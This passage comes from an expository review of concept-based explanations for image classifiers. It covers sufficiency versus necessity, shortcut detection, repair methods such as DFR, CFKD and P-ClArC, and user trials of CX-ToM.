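The search procedures also favour short explanations. The depth-bounded search covers every set of one or two concepts, but longer sets appear only if the hitting-set search happens to reach them. When saturation transfers {harbour, boat} to a photograph where only the harbour is needed, it shrinks the set to {harbour} and counts the photograph for the shorter set. There are also far more long sets than short ones, so images are less likely to share the same long set.

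### Coverage by sufficient sets

Dropping the requirement of minimality gives a fairer measure of what extra concepts contribute. The sufficient coverage of a set is the share of images in which it is sufficient, even if a smaller set would also be sufficient. If the head is monotone and signs are ignored, adding a concept never lowers this score, because any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. This did not always hold for real heads in the tests that restored erased concepts.

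Adding concepts to a sufficient set increases its coverage, whereas adding conditions to an anchor in Anchors reduces it. An anchor applies only to images that meet its conditions, so each new condition excludes some. A sufficient set of concepts places no conditions on the image. It keeps each concept at the strength it already has in the image, so each added concept gives the head more information. If the signs must also match, both effects occur, and a longer set can cover more or fewer images.

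The whole vocabulary has full sufficient coverage, so a high score is uninformative without the number of concepts used. A useful report would give the best coverage at each length, perhaps 60% with one concept and 90% with two for the ships in the table, so that readers can choose how many concepts to use. In this example the second concept adds 30 photographs, so a longer set can be useful.

A single merged set can cover more images than a list of minimal explanations. The list "{harbour} or {boat}" covers 75 of the 100 photographs, while the set {harbour, boat} is sufficient in 90. With a monotone head, merging the explanations on a list always gives a set that is sufficient wherever any of them was, so it covers at least as many images. However, the merged set does not show that one concept was often enough, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the network needs both to classify an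 image as a ship.

### Sufficient without being necessary

Even when a set of concepts is sufficient for a network's answer, the network may not depend on it, because other information could produce the same answer. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, measured how often this happens in vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. In one experiment, they showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of national flags and asked for each country's capital. They kept only the flags for which the model answered correctly when shown the flag and wrongly when shown a plain grey image instead.

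The model has to recognise the country before it can name the capital. Huang and Wang therefore chose up to 35 directions in the model's internal state for each country, each associated with a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. The directions for Canada include ones for "Canadian" and "maple". They then ran two tests on the part of the state that lies along these directions:

- For necessity, they ran the model on the flag but replaced this part with its counterpart from the grey image. The part is necessary if the answer becomes wrong.
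- For sufficiency, they ran the model on the grey image but inserted this part from the flag. The part is sufficient if the answer becomes right.

The inserted part recovered the correct capital in about 85% of cases, but it was both sufficient and necessary in only 15%. So in roughly 70% of cases, the model could name the capital either from the country directions alone or without them. In the terms used for concepts, the chosen part and everything outside it were each sufficient against the grey image. Huang and Wang suggest that other components also support the original answer.

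These tests are weaker than the formal definitions. Each test covers only one setting of the free components, because the grey image is a fixed baseline, and nobody checked whether fewer than 35 directions would have been enough. Length clearly mattered. Sets limited to different forms of the country's name rarely recovered the capital, and recovery improved markedly with larger sets. Even the largest set was rarely necessary.

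With directions for the capital itself instead of the country, necessity and sufficiency mostly coincided. Sets of 15, 25 and 35 directions recovered nearly every answer, and in most cases where the part was necessary, it was also sufficient. The two properties diverged only when the model had to reason from the country to its capital.

Huang and Wang repeated the country test with 25 directions on nine models from three families. In each family, the country directions were necessary less often in larger models. Sufficiency rose with model size in two families and fell in the third.

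## Using concept explanations to find a model's errors

An explanation is plausible if its concepts look relevant to the class, and faithful if its claim about the classifier is true. Suppose a classifier recognises ships only by the water around them. The explanation {hull} would be plausible but not faithful. The explanation {water} would be faithful, and it would reveal a weakness, because the classifier would probably miss a ship in a dry dock. A method that can return only concepts that look relevant is therefore of limited use for finding errors.

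The vocabulary largely determines how plausible the explanations are. Akash and colleagues ask a language model for phrases that suit each class, so their explanations look sensible whatever the classifier does. They also tried this on photographs of the retina, with phrases for signs of disease such as "drusen-like structures", the yellow deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration. The phrases mattered to the classifier, since their deletion score was 0.954, against 0.863 for the next-best method. But the classifier's balanced accuracy was only 0.755, so it misclassified about a quarter of the images in an average class. A list of disease signs cannot describe a cause elsewhere in the picture. For example, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia-detection network that relied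 on hospital-specific markers in the X-rays.

### A language model as the judge of plausibility

Canizales and colleagues start from general words, so their search can return concepts that make no sense for the class. To measure how often this happens, they used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to label every word in their base vocabulary as relevant or irrelevant to each behaviour. An explanation is fully plausible if all its positive concepts are relevant and all its negative ones are irrelevant. It is fully implausible if all its positive concepts are irrelevant and all its negative ones are relevant, and partially plausible otherwise.

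Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but a significant share were only partially plausible. CLIP generally had the highest percentage of plausible explanations, followed closely by ResNet18, and VGG19 had the lowest. The researchers warn that VGG19's result may be due to its poor mapping to CLIP's space rather than the network's own reasoning.

The instructions to the judge make the test lenient. They define a word as relevant if its presence gives useful information about the class, and one example is "wet" for "ship". But the paper also uses water in ship pictures as its example of a spurious concept, so a classifier that relied entirely on water could get a perfect score. For misclassified images, a word is relevant if it is associated with either the true or the predicted class, so an explanation of why a horse was mistaken for a car can pass by mentioning pasture or traffic.

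The scores also depend on the length of the explanation. If half the words in the vocabulary were relevant, a random set of one concept would be fully plausible half the time, while a random set of four would be fully plausible one time in 16 and partially plausible 14 times in 16. Comparing the explanations with random sets of the same length would show how much of their plausibility comes from the classifier.

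### "Fairy" and "coal" in a field of crops

Some of the explanations with the highest coverage are very strange. The top five for satellite images of annual crops that CLIP classified correctly include {fairy} and {coal}. One of the top five for ships is {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. The top five for images of seas and lakes that CLIP misclassified as forest include {smoke, rat, duck} and {fog, rat, duck}.

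One interpretation is that the classifier relies on a spurious feature. For example, "coal" might stand for dark soil, which may be common in the crop images. Canizales and colleagues favour this interpretation in general and conclude that their explanations can detect spurious reasoning.

The method itself may instead have produced the odd word. The vocabulary comes from captions of everyday photographs and may lack words for what a ploughed field looks like from above, in which case the search has to use the closest available direction. Erasing the named concept may also change more than that concept. A poor map between networks is a less likely cause here, because the concept vectors come from CLIP's own space.

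Comparing the erasure methods is an easy first check. The table lists some of the most common contrastive explanations and the share of images each covers.

| Images | Orthogonal erasure | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, horses and similar animals classified as cars | {wild} 67%, {taxi} 67% | {taxi} 100%, {driver} 100% |
| ResNet18, annual crops, correct | {brown} 100%, {box} 100% | {plate} 96%, {brown} 95%, {box} 91% |
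| VGG19, annual crops, correct | {modest} 90%, {memorial} 90% | {beach} 92%, {kite} 90% |

"Brown" is a good candidate for a concept that ResNet18 really uses, because both methods find it and fields are often brown. For VGG19, the two methods' top explanations share no concepts even though the network and images are the same, so these explanations depend heavily on how the concepts are erased.

VGG19's explanations also contradict one another, as they did for the misclassified lakes. With orthogonal erasure, the paper lists {modest} as sufficient in 96% of the crop images and {memorial} as contrastive in 90%. At least 86% of the images therefore have both explanations, and in those images {modest} is not really sufficient, so there is no need to work out what "modest" might mean in a field.

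It is easy to invent a reason for an odd word in an explanation. One frequent explanation for ships combines "bay" with a negative strength for "velvet". Canizales and colleagues suggest that the absence of velvet rules out the other sense of "bay", a colour of horse. But velvet is also the skin on growing antlers, and deer are one of the dataset's ten classes, so the pair could just as well mean "near the sea and not a deer". Replacing "bay" with "sea bay" and repeating the search would test the horse interpretation. If "velvet" only serves to exclude horses, it should no longer be needed.

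### Planting a shortcut

To distinguish between the two readings, researchers need a classifier for which they already know what features it relies on. They could train one on pictures in which nearly every ship, and nothing else, has a small copyright tag in the corner, and a second on pictures in which the tag is equally common in every class. The tag would help only the first classifier predict the class during training. Researchers could confirm that this classifier relies on the tag by testing it on ships without tags. They would then run the same search on both classifiers, with "copyright tag" in the vocabulary.

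| Tag in explanations of the first classifier | Tag in explanations of the second | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The explanations reflect what the classifier relies on |
| Yes | Yes | They may only reflect what is in the picture |
| No | No | The method misses a real shortcut |

Repeating the search without "copyright tag" in the vocabulary would show how a shortcut appears in the explanations when there is no word for it. Odd words that appeared only for the first classifier would probably be substitutes for the tag, while those that appeared for both would more likely come from the method. A tag also suits this test better than the sea does, because an encoder is unlikely to infer a removed tag from the rest of the picture.

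Kazmierczak and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with black cats and white cars. They showed that changing one concept can reveal a planted shortcut if the vocabulary has a word for it. Canizales and colleagues did not run such a test, so we cannot tell from their results which reading of "fairy" and "coal" is right.

Delzer and Bender built datasets that could be used to study whether concept explanations reveal a model's errors. In each dataset, one feature determines the class, and another, misleading feature is strongly correlated with the class. The correlation is also present in the validation images, which researchers use to choose between models, so a classifier that relies on the misleading feature still appears accurate. They used these datasets to compare ways of repairing classifiers.

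### From misclassified trucks to a repair

Canizales and colleagues present contrastive explanations of misclassified images as possible repairs. One of their cases is a group of truck images, apparently 40 judging by the published percentages, that ResNet18 misclassified. With LEACE, {civic} is a contrastive explanation for 75% of these images, {taxi} for 70%, {van} for 65% and {golf} for 58%. Civic and Golf are car models, so the network probably detected features of smaller vehicles in these trucks.

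An erasure can change the network's prediction without correcting it, because the new class may not be "truck". Recording the new class after each erasure would show how many trucks the network then classifies correctly.

Erasing "civic" from every image would also make ResNet18 mislabel most of the cars it now classifies correctly, since {civic} is a contrastive explanation for 88% of them under the same erasure method. The erasure would affect about 30 misclassified trucks, and not all of those would be relabeled "truck".

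The explanation is more useful as a guide to the training data. Someone could look at the 30 trucks, check whether they are mostly pickups or delivery vans, and add more pictures of that type labelled "truck". The repair methods that Delzer and Bender compare include several ways to do something similar:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the final layer, on a small set in which the misleading feature is equally common in each class.
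- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds generated pictures to the training data to break the misleading correlation.
- P-ClArC removes the direction of the misleading feature from the network's internal vectors. This suits a copyright tag, which should never matter, better than "civic", which is useful for recognising real cars.

Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective, although Bender also led the work that introduced it. All the other methods in their study require labels showing which pictures contain the misleading feature. People rarely have such labels, and an automatic tool that groups heatmaps worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal. Concept strengths could help, for example by separating trucks with a high strength for "taxi" from other trucks. But Moayeri and colleagues' results suggest that with strengths based on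 text, many individual pictures would be labelled wrongly.

Checking a repair is also hard when the mistakes are rare. If half of the 40 trucks went into training, only 20 would remain for testing, and a change in two or three answers could be due to chance. Delzer and Bender consider the shortage of such images in validation sets a significant obstacle to choosing a reliable model.

### Trials with people

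An explanation helps someone find errors if it lets them predict when the model will go wrong. In Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's 2018 paper on Anchors, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw no explanations or linear explanations, which give each feature a weight. The conditions in an anchor probably helped people judge when they could rely on it.

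Akula and colleagues tested CX-ToM, their method of explaining image classifications through concepts to add or remove, in a larger comparison. They randomly assigned people without a background in computer vision to groups of 12, and a smaller number of experts to groups of five. Each person first studied 25 pictures with the network's answers and, in all but one group, one type of explanation. They then tried to predict what the network would do with eight new pictures, shown without answers or explanations. The table gives the average scores for some of the groups.

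| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LIME, which scores image regions | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| TCAV concepts | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Fault-lines, not adapted to the user | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| CX-ToM, fault-lines chosen to suit the user | 72.1% | 74.5% |

The gap between CX-ToM and no explanation is large. The benefit of adapting the explanations to the user is much less certain, because it is three percentage points, or about three of the 96 predictions a non-expert group made.

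The scores are hard to interpret. Akula and colleagues define them by whether people correctly predicted the network's success or failure. But they give the score for random guessing as 6.6%, which suggests people chose one class from about 15 rather than making a yes-or-no judgement. They also report a standard deviation of only 1.1 points for the non-experts who used CX-ToM. If a person's score is the share of eight pictures predicted correctly, it can change only in steps of 12.5 points, and scores averaging 72.1% must have a standard deviation of at least about 5 points.

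The most useful figure for finding errors would be how often people predicted the network's mistakes. The published score combines the network's mistakes with its correct answers, so people could do well by learning when the network is right. Because noisy concepts were removed by hand, the trial also does not show how people would handle an explanation like {fairy}.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to the practical problem, people had to say which of two networks was more reliable. They saw predictions and explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate ResNet-50 for pictures that both had classified correctly. People given CX-ToM explanations chose ResNet-50 with an average confidence of 7.7 out of 9. Those given TCAV or Grad-CAM explanations also chose ResNet-50, but with an average confidence of 4.9 and 2.6 respectively. Each group had only four people.

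Fault-lines need not be minimal or change the class, so these results do not apply to minimal sets of concepts found by search. Canizales and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. A trial could use the classifier with the planted copyright tag. One group would see minimal sets, another equally long lists of the strongest concepts, and a third only the classifier's answers. All three groups would then look at new pictures, including ships without a tag and trucks with one, and predict which ones the classifier will get wrong.
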